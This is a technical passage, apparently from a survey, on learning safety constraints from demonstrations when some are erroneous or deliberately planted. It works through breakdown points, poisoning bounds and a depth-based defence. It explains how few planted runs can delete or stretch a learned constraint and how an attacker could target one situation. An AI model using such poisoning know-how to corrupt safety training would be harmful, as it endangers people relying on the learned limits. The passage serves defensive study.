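Stocking and colleagues' formula for the case of no errors and no violations has a minus sign where there should be a plus under Bayes' rule. With p = 0.5, q = 0.2 and a single clean demonstration, it gives a probability of 5 instead of the correct 0.56.

The table shows the probability of the constraint after 50 demonstrations, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2.

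| Runs that enter the region | No error allowed (δ = 0) | 1% error rate (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9994 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005 |

Each violation now divides the odds by 24.75 instead of reducing them to zero. If the learner accepts a constraint with a probability above one half, its breakdown point rises from 1 in 50 to 4 in 50.

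The gain increases with the number of demonstrations. With an even prior, the probability falls below one half when the share of violating runs exceeds

ln[(1 − δ)/(1 − q)] / ln[q(1 − δ)/(δ(1 − q))],

which is 6.6% in this example. An attacker would need 4 bad runs out of 50 or 34 out of 500, whereas the veto needs only one in either case. The severity of a violation makes no difference, because a run that enters the region counts once however far it goes in. For the convex hull, severity was what mattered.

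The critical share always lies between δ and q, so it can't exceed the rate at which unconstrained agents would break the rule. A constraint that few agents would want to break is therefore easy to delete. If q is 2%, 50 clean runs raise the constraint's probability only from 0.5 to 0.62, and one violation lowers it to 0.45. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Their method never found this ban because the goal was to the right, so agents would rarely have moved that way even without it. Such a rule may matter a great deal in a later task where breaking it is worthwhile.

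Tolerance also makes it easier to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. An unconstrained agent with q = 0.2 has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of avoiding the region in all 50 runs. The tolerant rule still infers a constraint if the agent enters up to three times, which raises the chance of a false constraint to about 1 in 180. Over a list of 100 such candidates, the tolerant rule would infer more than 0.5 false constraints on average.

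The calculation assumes that errors are independent, in which case the chance of four or more accidental errors in 50 runs is about 0.16%. But one faulty sensor could easily cause four at once, and an attacker who can add four runs doesn't depend on chance. Raising δ to 5% helps only somewhat, since the critical share is then 11%, or 6 runs out of 50.

### What a neural learner does with a violating run

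Lists of candidate constraints become unmanageable when a robot has dozens of joints and sensors. Neural inverse constrained reinforcement learning replaces the list with a neural network that gives every state–action pair a feasibility φ(s, a) between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues explain in their driving benchmark that the product of these values along a trajectory replaces the indicator in the likelihood. Training raises φ at the steps in the demonstrations and lowers it at the steps the learner's own policy takes. The policy then adapts to the new φ, and the two updates alternate until the policy matches the demonstrators.

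A simplified case shows what happens to the veto. Suppose there is one region, and entering it multiplies a run's feasibility by φ. If k of N demonstrations enter it, the part of the likelihood that depends on φ is

φ^k / (1 − q + qφ)^N.

For k < qN, this is largest at

φ = k(1 − q) / [q(N − k)].

With q = 0.2 and 50 demonstrations, φ is 0 when no demonstration enters the region, 0.08 when one does, and 0.26 when three do. It reaches 1 only when ten demonstrations, or 20%, enter the region. The constraint fades gradually as the demonstrators' behaviour approaches that of unconstrained agents. This happens without an explicit model of error, because the network uses intermediate values.

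The learner usually uses φ to limit the final policy by treating 1 − φ as a cost and keeping the expected total below a small threshold. With one violation in 50, entering the region has a cost of 0.92, so a threshold of 0.05 allows the policy to enter in about 5% of its runs. With nine violations, the cost falls to 0.12 and the policy may enter in 41% of its runs. A real network also generalises, so a violation at one point can raise φ at nearby points that no demonstrator visited.

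In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn soft constraints, such as using no more than three units of energy per run on average. They note that soft constraints can accommodate noisy sensors and some violations by the experts. Their method fixes a threshold β and learns the cost function by training an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current costs, then raising the cost of the agent's behavior as far as it can without pushing the demonstrators' average cost above β.

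Suppose that k of the N demonstrations contain a violation and the others have zero cost. The learner can then assign the violation a cost of up to βN/k before the average cost reaches the limit β. At that maximum, a policy stays within the limit only if it commits the violation in at most k/N of its runs. One bad demonstration in 50 therefore leads to a constraint that permits the violation in 2% of runs, which is harmless for energy use but far too high for running red lights. With CoCoRL, by contrast, the optimiser could give the bad demonstration any weight.

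This is also a best case, because the learner has to find the highest cost that the demonstrations allow. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges to the experts' behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover the practical version, which simplifies one step. The practical version also uses a second network, trained on the demonstrated steps, to judge how closely the agent's runs resemble the demonstrations, and it gives less weight to runs that do. A single violator should hardly affect that judgement, but if many demonstrators commit the same violation, it begins to look typical and the learner becomes less likely to raise its cost.

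*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method estimates the fraction of people who would judge each trajectory safe. It represents its uncertainty about this fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions, whose two parameters act roughly like counts of examples for and against. It then uses a value low enough that the true fraction exceeds it with the chosen confidence.

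A violating run adds to the count in favour of similar behaviour. With one run for and none against, the average estimate is 0.67, but the cautious value at 90% confidence is only 0.32. Caution about small samples therefore also gives some protection against rare errors. But if ten demonstrators commit the same violation, the cautious value rises to 0.81. The stated confidence accounts for limited data but assumes that all the demonstrations are feasible. Under this method, users also collect more demonstrations when the constraint is too strict for good performance, which would bring in more violations if the proportion of violators stayed the same.

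### Experiments with violating demonstrators

Liu and colleagues tested four neural methods on demonstrations that break the true constraint. They used five simulated robots, each with a limit on how far it could move in one direction. To create violations they made the expert act at random some of the time, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violating step. They compared these methods:

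- GACL trains a network to tell the demonstrators' steps from the learner's, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for steps that look unlike a demonstrator's.
- BC2L trains a similar classifier but uses its output as a cost to keep under a threshold.
- MECL is the maximum-likelihood method with the feasibility network.
- VICRL learns a distribution over feasibilities in place of a single value.

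As the share of demonstrations containing violations rose, the learned policies generally broke the constraint more often and earned less reward without breaking it. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust of the four methods, although its performance dropped sharply when 80% of demonstrations contained violations. Liu and colleagues concluded that designing a method robust to violations remained an open challenge.

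MECL's resistance fits the formula for φ. The simulated "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner, runs backwards more easily than forwards, and the constraint stops it from going too far back, so an unconstrained robot tends to break it. If it did so in 95% of runs, the formula would give a feasibility of 0.01 with 20% violators, 0.05 with 50% and 0.21 with 80%. The 95% is only an illustration, but with any similarly high rate the constraint survives a majority of violators and then weakens quickly as their share grows. For a rule that unconstrained robots seldom break, 20% violators could already be too many for the constraint to survive.

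Ranking methods by robustness also requires a baseline, so the table gives the percentage of test runs in which each method's policy broke the constraint after learning from clean demonstrations.

| Robot | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |

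Even with clean data, MECL's policies broke the constraint in 40% of half-cheetah runs and 88% of swimmer runs. Its violation rate therefore had less room to rise, and being the least affected by violators doesn't make it safe. Part of the problem lies outside constraint inference. Liu and colleagues note that their policy training procedure doesn't guarantee that a policy obeys the learned constraint, even if that constraint is correct.

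In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens measured the learned constraint itself. Their agent had to cross a flat area from the bottom left to the top right, with part of the area off limits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the positions that the demonstrators visited. It reconstructs familiar positions well and unfamiliar ones badly. They then trained an agent that ignored the constraint, and they looked along its paths for positions that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The demonstrators had avoided these positions even though they were worth visiting, so the method treated them as probably forbidden. A second network turned them into a readable rule.

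They then replaced some demonstrators with agents that ignored the constraint and took the direct route. The overlap in the table is the area the learned and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Violators | Learned forbidden region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
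| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method works with up to 20% violators. The overlap doesn't show whether the learned rules are too strict or too loose, but the rules themselves do. At 10% and 20% violators, the lower edge of the forbidden region moves down from 7.6 to 6.2 and then to 4.4, so the learned constraint is mostly too strict, which mainly inconveniences the agent. At 30%, the edge jumps up to 13.8, which lets the agent drive through a wide band that the rule learned from clean data had forbidden.

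A likely reason for the sudden change is that the autoencoder reconstructs a rare path badly, even if a demonstrator took it, and so still flags it as forbidden. Once enough violators have taken the same path, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct it and stops flagging it. Baert and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one simple task with two coordinates, so the 20% limit may not hold elsewhere.

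None of the violators in these experiments was trying to mislead the learner. Liu and colleagues' experts acted at random, which scatters violations over many places, and Baert and colleagues' violators were taking a shortcut. An attacker who knew the method could concentrate every bad demonstration on one stretch of the boundary, or target a rule that unconstrained agents seldom break. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about careless demonstrators but very little about sabotage.

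### Small recording errors and different vehicles

Newer work, such as Zhang and colleagues' 2026 procedure, has mostly extended constraint inference to harder settings while still assuming safe demonstrations. Another example, *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025), studies robots that have noisy sensors and correct their course as they go. It assumes that the demonstrator has planned for the worst possible noise, and so satisfies the constraint in every case, and that no small change would improve the plan. Such a plan must satisfy a known set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and the learner searches for constraints under which the recorded behaviour satisfies them.

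Chiu and colleagues also prove that when recordings are corrupted in transmission, the error in the learned feedback law, the rule by which the demonstrator corrects course, grows at most in proportion to the transmission error. This is reassuring about slightly inaccurate sensors, but it gives no protection against gross errors. If somebody replaces a recording with one that is 1,000 times further off, the bound becomes 1,000 times larger. The result also concerns only the feedback law, and an accurate feedback law does not by itself guarantee an accurate constraint.

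*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines what these methods learn even when every demonstration is safe. Safe demonstrators avoid both states in which failure has already happened, such as touching a tree, and states in which it has become inevitable, such as being five metres from the tree at full speed. The paper proves that an idealised learner recovers the set containing both kinds of state, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube, and that this set depends on the demonstrator's vehicle.

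A demonstration can therefore also be bad when nobody has broken a rule or mislabeled anything. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 9 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. A lorry travelling at the same speed but braking at 5 needs 90. A recording of the car at that speed, 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, is a safe demonstration for cars, but used to train a lorry, it shows a state from which the lorry cannot avoid a crash.

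A single violation can also delete a constraint in the idealised learner. It scores each state by comparing how often an unconstrained agent visits it with how often demonstrators do, and the score is infinite only where demonstrators never go. In the theorem, the forbidden set consists of the states with infinite scores, so one violating visit makes a state's score finite and removes it from the set. A practical system could use a finite cut-off instead. If unconstrained agents spent 20% of their time in a state and demonstrators 2%, the score would be ln 10, or about 2.3, and a cut-off of 2 would still forbid it. Lowering the cut-off preserves constraints despite more violations, but it also forbids more states that safe demonstrators merely visit less often than an unconstrained agent would.

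Short recordings are especially risky. The theorem relies on safe runs never containing a state of inevitable failure, since a driver who enters one will eventually fail. But if a recording ends one second before the crash, a checker who looks only for collisions will approve it, and the learner will count the driver's last position as one that safe drivers visit.

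## What no learner can achieve once some demonstrations are bad

Two different safe sets can produce exactly the same recorded data, in which case no learner can determine from the data which set is the true one. This limit applies even to the learners that can tolerate the single bad demonstration that stretches a convex hull or deletes a constraint.

### A manoeuvre in 3% of the demonstrations

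In 3% of a large set of demonstrations, the driver crosses a solid line to get past a stopped bus. The learner must decide whether this is safe, knowing only that up to 3% of the demonstrations may be bad.

If 3% of the demonstrations show a particular manoeuvre, it may be a legitimate one that 3% of good drivers perform, or a dangerous one that no good driver performs and that appears only in recordings somebody planted. If the planted recordings are good imitations, the data look the same either way. A learner that accepts the manoeuvre with probability p is wrong with probability p if the recordings are planted and 1 − p if they are genuine, so in one of the two cases it is wrong at least half the time. More demonstrations from the same sources would not help, because they would only measure the 3% more precisely.

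In Huber's contamination model, this can happen to any two distributions of good data whose total variation distance is at most

ε/(1 − ε).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. At ε = 3% the limit is 3.09%, slightly above 3% because bad data can also make a manoeuvre look rarer than it is. If 3.09% of good drivers cross the line and none of the bad recordings show a crossing, crossings make up 0.97 × 3.09%, or 3%, of the whole set.

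The developer can at least choose which mistake to risk. A learner that rejects everything seen in 3% of demonstrations or fewer will never accept the planted manoeuvre, but it may leave the car stuck behind the bus. A learner that accepts anything seen in 3% of demonstrations has a breakdown point of at most 3%, because the planted recordings could have shown the most dangerous driving possible. A learner that can pick up rarer safe behaviour can therefore be defeated by fewer bad demonstrations.

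### The bound for malicious errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned this kind of argument into a bound on error rates. They work in the "probably approximately correct" model, in which a learner sees examples from inside and outside an unknown set and must output a rule that, with high probability, makes few errors on new examples from the same source. Here the unknown set is the safe set. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary gets to supply anything it likes with probability ε. To guarantee an error rate below e on both safe and unsafe examples, the learner needs

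ε < e/(1 + e).

If a share ε of the demonstrations is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5.3% when ε = 5%.

The proof needs only four behaviours. Ordinary driving is certainly safe and ramming other cars is certainly unsafe. Of crossing the line and using the bus lane, one is safe and the other is not. Whichever is safe makes up 5.26% of safe driving, and whichever is unsafe makes up 5.26% of unsafe driving. The adversary puts the unsafe one among the examples marked "safe" and the safe one among those marked "unsafe". With ε = 5%, the examples marked "safe" then look like this:

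| Behaviour | If crossing the line is safe | If using the bus lane is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 90% | 90% |
| Crossing the line | 5%, genuine | 5%, planted |
| Using the bus lane | 5%, planted | 5%, genuine |

The examples marked "unsafe" match in the same way, with ramming in place of ordinary driving. A rule that is right about both disputed behaviours in one case is wrong about both in the other, and each mistake adds 5.26 percentage points to its error rate. If ε is larger than the adversary needs, the adversary can supply honest examples some of the time, so a larger ε can't help the learner.

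The theorem requires that two of the candidate safe sets overlap, that each contains something the other lacks, and that something lies outside both. It covers only learners that must work however common each behaviour is, but it holds for any amount of computing power and any number of examples. Just under the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if ε is below the limit by a small Δ, the learner needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is.

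*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that a learner with enough data can get close to the bound by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Finding that rule may take impractically long.

Most constraint learners are in a worse position, because they see only approved demonstrations. Suppose there are eleven rare manoeuvres, ten safe and one deadly. Each safe one makes up 1% of good driving, and an attacker adds the deadly one equally often, which takes just under 1% of the data. The learner then can't tell the eleven apart. If it rejects them all, it loses 10% of safe driving. If it accepts one at random, it has a 1 in 11 chance of picking the deadly one, and accepting more raises that chance. Kearns and Li prove that with t manoeuvres and an allowed error of e, a learner that sees only approved examples and must fail less than one time in t can tolerate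 a malicious share of less than e/(t − 1). For e = 10% and t = 11 that is 1%, compared with a limit of 9.1% from the general theorem.

### Adversaries who choose what to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's model, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced a model in which the adversary chooses them, as in the strong contamination model. The lowest error that a definite yes-or-no rule can guarantee under nasty noise is 2ε.

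To see why, suppose 100 of 1,000 labeled examples show the same disputed manoeuvre. The adversary can corrupt 50 examples, so it reverses half of the labels on that manoeuvre. The learner then sees 50 "safe" labels and 50 "unsafe" labels, whether or not the manoeuvre is safe. Whichever answer it chooses may be wrong on about 10% of the examples.

A randomised rule can do better by answering "safe" half the time, so that it is wrong on about 5% of the examples in either case. Blanc found the best possible error rates for such rules. The table gives the limits for ε = 5%, assuming plenty of data.

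| Adversary | Definite rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a random 5% of examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Chooses which 5% to replace | 10% | 7.5% |
| Chooses which 5% to relabel | 10% | 5% |

The 7.5% falls to 5% if the learner knows how common each behaviour is, or can estimate it from a trusted sample of unlabeled behaviour. These gains are less useful for safety than they look, because a car that chooses at random, with even odds, whether to perform a dangerous manoeuvre still performs it half the time, and a planner that can query repeatedly will soon have the manoeuvre approved.

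A guarantee against an adversary who corrupts a random subset of demonstrations doesn't always hold against an insider who chooses which ones to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, prove that the guarantee largely carries over for efficient learners that work with any distribution of examples, although the error rate rises by about ε. For learners designed around one known distribution, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that the share of corrupted examples an efficient learner can tolerate may be smaller against the insider by an arbitrarily large factor.

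### Why a small average error can still be dangerous

A learned constraint's error rate is an average over examples from the same source as the training data. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may ignore very unlikely examples, because they add almost nothing to its error. But an optimiser can choose a behaviour far more often than it occurs in the data. If the learned safe set wrongly includes a manoeuvre that saves two minutes on every trip, the car may violate the constraint on every trip, even if the learned rule is right about 95% of examples.

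An attacker who cares about one situation can also concentrate the bad demonstrations there. If 1,000 demonstrations are spread evenly over ten junctions, ten bad ones are 1% of all the data but 10% of the data for a single junction. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who knows the test case before corrupting the sample. The lowest achievable error depends on d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. Earlier work had shown that this error is proportional to dε if some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly.

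Chornomaz and colleagues prove that when no candidate fits perfectly, the error beyond that of the best candidate grows roughly as √(dε). Only a randomised learner can achieve this, because a small amount of targeted poisoning can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, dε is 0.1 and √(dε) is about 0.32. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show that the error at the junction the attacker has chosen can be much larger than the 1% contamination fraction.

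### The limit of one half

The median's breakdown point is about one half, and no reasonable location estimate can do better. If the five drivers have top speeds of 31, 33, 34, 36 and 38 metres per second, an attacker can add 51, 53, 54, 56 and 58, which are the same speeds plus 20. The ten numbers would be identical if the faster group were honest and the attacker had added the slower one. The estimate is therefore the same in both cases, but the correct value is 20 higher in the second, so the estimate is off by at least 10 in one of them. If the attacker shifts the copies by a million instead of 20, that error is at least half a million.

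This argument assumes that adding a constant to every speed adds the same constant to the estimate. The limit does not apply to a learner that always outputs 34, but only because its output does not depend on the data.

Learners often cannot tolerate contamination of even up to one half. For data with several features, Nagy and Dvořák study regions of points with the greatest halfspace depth (the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through a point). When the good data are symmetric, the innermost regions withstand contamination of up to about one third. Limits on behaviour are even harder to protect, because they depend on the few drivers who come close to them. If a learner sets the speed limit at the 95th percentile of demonstrated speeds, an attacker who supplies just over 5% of the data can raise it to any value.

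When more than half of the demonstrations are bad, an attacker can make the bad data look like the truth and the good data look like the contamination. A shared bad habit can have the same effect without any coordination. Nearly half of the Waymo drivers failed to keep strictly to the three-second rule. If 60% of drivers follow at one second, a learner cannot tell from their recordings whether one second is the true limit or a common violation of a three-second limit.

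### When nobody knows how noisy the expert is

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that is meant to match a clean expert but observes only a noisy one. At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise samples an action from a noise distribution. A learner given neither ε nor the noise distribution may be unable to recover the clean policy.

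Their example has a single situation and an expert with noise rate α who always takes the same action, such as waiting behind the bus. The learner knows only that the noise rate is at most α. A second expert, with a lower noise rate ε, takes that action with probability (1 − α)/(1 − ε) and otherwise deliberately does what the noise would have done. The learner can't tell the two apart from their demonstrations. With α = 3%, the data fit an expert who always waits and has 3% noise, one who crosses the line on purpose 3% of the time and has no noise, and one who crosses on purpose 2% of the time and has 1% noise.

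Sriraman and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the clean policy if it can keep questioning the noisy expert and three conditions hold. The clean expert must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. The noise must put a probability of at most ρ on any one action. And the highest possible noise rate α must satisfy

α(1 + ρ) < 1.

The expert's action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and noise produces any particular wrong action with probability at most αρ. The inequality makes 1 − α larger than αρ, so the expert's action is the most common one. If all the noise can fall on one action, ρ is 1 and α must be below one half, as with location estimates. α can be as high as 99% if the noise spreads evenly over 100 actions.

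The argument depends heavily on assuming that the expert is deterministic, which rules out an expert who crosses the line 3% of the time in the same situation. This assumption is more plausible when the recordings contain enough detail. If drivers cross only when the bus has its hazard lights on, and the recordings include the lights, then they nearly always cross in that situation.

Even when the learner knows the noise exactly, an error early in a fixed recording can also take the expert somewhere the clean expert would never go, and the rest of the run may then reveal little. With 10% noise and 100 steps, only about 1 run in 38,000 is free of errors. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can instead ask the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, an earlier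 mistake by the expert no longer affects its later answers. The number of rounds needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the task, and under the three conditions above it doesn't depend on the length.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert with a 20% chance of making its first error at each step. After that error, the expert's remaining steps were random. Training on recorded answers taught the model nothing. Standard methods of querying the expert also failed, even after more than a million interactions, but the new method reached perfect accuracy. It differed mainly in that the model always took its most likely next step while practising, so its own random slips didn't lead it into useless situations. The experiments were small, and the theory assumes a fixed noise distribution, so neither covers an attacker who adapts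 to the learner.

### Honest mistakes

These bounds may seem far too pessimistic for annotators who mislabel by accident rather than on purpose. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, a learner with enough data can reach arbitrarily high accuracy. With 20% of labels wrong, for example, annotators still label each manoeuvre correctly about 80% of the time, so the majority label is right. Kearns proved in 1998 that a computationally efficient learner can tolerate such errors on a broad class of problems, namely those it can solve using only approximate averages over the data.

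This optimistic result needs examples of both labels. A constraint learner that sees only approved runs cannot count how often annotators rejected a manoeuvre. Kearns and Li prove that for such a learner even random labeling errors bring back the limit of e/(1 + e), if it knows only an upper bound on the error rate. The limit returns because random errors can produce the same data as an attack. For example, if crossing the solid line is the only unsafe thing that drivers do, honest annotators who mistakenly approve some of those runs have the same effect on the data as an attacker who plants them.

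Errors cancel out only if they are also evenly spread. If most annotators misjudge a gap of 19 metres as 20, the majority label for that gap is wrong, and more annotators of the same kind won't correct it. The worst-case bounds overstate the likely damage from carelessness, since honest mistakes tend to be milder than sabotage. But a developer who has only the approved runs can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

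### Information from outside the demonstrations

Each of these limits arises because different possible truths would produce the same data, so a learner can overcome it with any evidence that tells them apart. A small set of trusted demonstrations is often enough. If 3% of good drivers really cross the line, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 100 verified good drivers will cross it. If none does, the recordings of crossings in the main set are probably bad.

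Physics can settle some cases without recordings of more drivers. If passing the bus takes five seconds and oncoming cars travel at 14 metres per second, the driver needs to see at least 70 metres of clear road. Passing with 50 metres of visibility is unsafe, however many recordings show drivers doing it. But physics can't settle whether cars may use the bus lane, because that is a convention.

Labeled violations also help with conventions. Kearns and Li study rules that depend only on how many of n yes-or-no features are present. For n = 20, no learner that sees only approved examples can reach a target error of 10% unless less than about 0.5% of its examples are malicious. A simple method that also sees rejected examples tolerates 1.25%. It accepts any count that appears at least as often among the approved examples as among the rejected ones. Labeled violations raise the limit but don't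 remove it, because they can be contaminated too.

The most direct remedy is to ask an expert about the disputed manoeuvre. If five experts answer independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker must not control the experts, and they must not all share the same bad habit.

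## Accepting only what several demonstrations support

A convex hull accepts anything that a single demonstrator did, so one bad demonstration can stretch it far. The direct repair is a *corroboration rule*, which accepts a behaviour as safe only if several separate demonstrations support it. Suppose speed is the only feature, and the five drivers have top speeds of 31, 33, 34, 36 and 38 metres per second. The learner could set the limit at the second-highest speed, which is 36. If somebody adds a false recording of 60, the limit rises only to 38, which an honest driver did reach. An attacker would need two false recordings to raise the limit to 60.

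With two features, applying this rule to each feature separately can make the learner accept unsafe behavior even when the data is clean. Take the earlier constraint that speeding and tailgating may total at most 4, and suppose three good drivers are at each corner of its safe triangle, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The second-highest value of each feature is 4, so the learner would accept (4, 4), which totals 8, twice the limit. *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint* (Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for robots that have to agree on a meeting point. If they settle each coordinate separately, they can end up outside the region that the well-behaved robots span.

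### Halfspace depth

Tukey proposed a better way to count support in 1975. Draw a flat cut through a point x (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and count the demonstrations on one side, including any on the cut itself. The *halfspace depth* of x is the smallest count that any such cut can give:

depth(x) = min over directions u of #{ i : u · f(π_i) ≥ u · x }.

*Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2015) uses D_k for the set of points with depth at least k. A point outside the hull has depth 0, because some cut through it leaves every demonstration on one side. D_1 is therefore the hull, and each later region lies inside the previous one. With a single feature, D_k runs from the k-th lowest value to the k-th highest.

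Demonstrators don't have to do the same thing to support a point x. When a cut separates more speeding from less, everyone who speeds at least as much as x supports it. But x is accepted only if it has at least k supporters in every direction.

In the earlier worked example, each corner of the triangle had one good driver, and a bad one at (9, 9) stretched the hull. D_2 for these four drivers is the single point (2, 2), where the diagonals of the four-sided hull cross. That point is safe, with a cost of exactly 4, but a learned safe set containing one policy is of little use. With three good drivers at each corner and two bad ones at (9, 9), any cut through a point of the triangle has at least one corner, and so at least three drivers, on each side. For any point outside the triangle, some cut through it has at most the two bad drivers on its outer side. D_3 is therefore exactly the true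 safe set, while the hull still reaches (9, 9).

### Why the region is safe

If fewer than k demonstrations are bad, every point of D_k lies in the hull of the good ones:

1. Suppose that a point x lies outside the hull of the good demonstrations.
2. Then some flat cut through x has all the good demonstrations strictly on the other side.
3. Only bad demonstrations can be on x's side, and there are fewer than k of them, so the depth of x is less than k.

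Every policy in D_k is thus a mixture of good demonstrations, and CoCoRL's proof shows that such mixtures are safe. Liu, Luo and Zuo (2018), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, prove that a finite number of flat faces bounds each depth region, even when many data points coincide or line up. Those faces can replace the hull's faces in the inferred CMDP, and the rest of CoCoRL can stay as it is.

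Abbas and colleagues prove the geometric part for networks in which an attacker controls some of the robots. Dutta and Pisula (2026), in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*, prove it in a few lines for computers that must agree on a vector. Applying the geometric result to learned constraints is an extrapolation, and neither paper tests it. The nearest experiment is a simulation by Abbas and colleagues of 120 robots, 20 of them hostile. Whether the hostile robots stood still, oscillated or moved away, the other 100 converged on a common point.

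The definition of depth also limits the damage when the bad demonstrations are numerous but mild. Take any cost j and cut through x along the points that cost the same as x. If x has depth k, at least k demonstrations are on the expensive side of this cut, so

J_j(x) ≤ the k-th highest value of cost j among the demonstrations.

For the hull, k is 1, so the bound is the cost of the worst demonstration. Suppose instead that 60 out of 200 drivers exceed the threshold of 4, nine of them with a cost of 18 and the rest with costs of at most 4.3. No policy in D_10 costs more than 4.3. Traffic data often look like this, with many small violations and a few gross errors. The bound also applies to each cost separately, so D_10 stays safe even if nine drivers break the speeding limit and nine others break the tailgating limit, for a total of 18 bad demonstrations.

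D_k is the largest set that is certain to lie within the hull of the good demonstrations when a developer knows only that fewer than k demonstrations are bad. If a point x has a depth below k, some cut through it has fewer than k demonstrations on one side. Those may be precisely the bad ones, in which case x lies outside the hull of the good ones.

### How many bad demonstrations it takes

An attacker who places k bad demonstrations at one point gives that point a depth of at least k, however dangerous it is. Fewer than k bad demonstrations can do no harm, but k of them can make the learner accept the worst policy available. The safety version of the breakdown point is therefore k/n for this rule, compared with 1/n for the hull.

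Statisticians usually set the depth as a share δ of the data instead of a count. Nagy and Dvořák give the breakdown point of the resulting region, drawing on earlier work by Donoho and Gasko. Starting from n clean points, the number of added points that can move the region without limit is

m = ⌈nδ/(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the breakdown point is m/(n + m). The 1 − δ appears because added points also raise the total, so m points in one place reach the required share once m ≥ δ(n + m). With 200 clean demonstrations and δ = 5%, nδ/(1 − δ) is about 10.5. The attacker needs 11 points, or 5.2% of the enlarged set.

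The formula holds for δ up to Π/(1 + Π), where Π is the largest depth share of any point. For large samples from a smooth symmetric distribution, Π is one half, which gives the one-third limit for symmetric data. With d features, the limit is at least 1/(d + 2).

Rounding makes the formula overstate how many added points it takes to break the hull. Setting δ = 1/n gives m = 2, although one added point is enough. A share of 1/n among n + 1 points rounds up to two points, so the formula describes D_2 of the enlarged set. Using a fixed count k avoids this problem, since k added points can break D_k and the hull is the case k = 1.

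The right k depends on how many bad demonstrations the developer expects. If each of 200 demonstrations has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the hull has only about a 13% chance of containing no bad demonstration. D_6 is safe if at most five are bad, which has a probability of about 98%. With 2,000 demonstrations, k = 31 raises that to about 99%, even though 31 is only 1.6% of the data, compared with 3% for 6 out of 200. Unlike the hull, a depth rule therefore benefits from more data, because k can be a smaller share of the total and the learner can cut off less without being less safe.

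### What the rule cuts off

The rule also excludes some genuinely safe behaviour near the edge of the safe set. Suppose a very large number of safe drivers are spread evenly over the same triangle, and the rule requires a depth of 5%. A car that speeds and tailgates equally can reach a combined total of 3.90, almost the full 4. But the highest speeding total in the region is only about 3.1, because few drivers are near the corner at (4, 0) and a small cut removes them. Sharp corners lose more than long flat edges, and a linear reward always sends the optimiser to a corner.

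A depth rule can exclude rare manoeuvres from the learned safe set entirely. Suppose six out of 200 good drivers cross a solid line to get past a stopped bus, and the other 194 never cross it. With k = 11, any policy that includes even an occasional crossing has a depth of at most 6, so the rule forbids crossing. It can permit crossing only if k is 6 or less, but then six planted recordings of something dangerous would be enough to make it permit that too. Although this choice is unavoidable, a depth rule makes it explicit in a single number, k.

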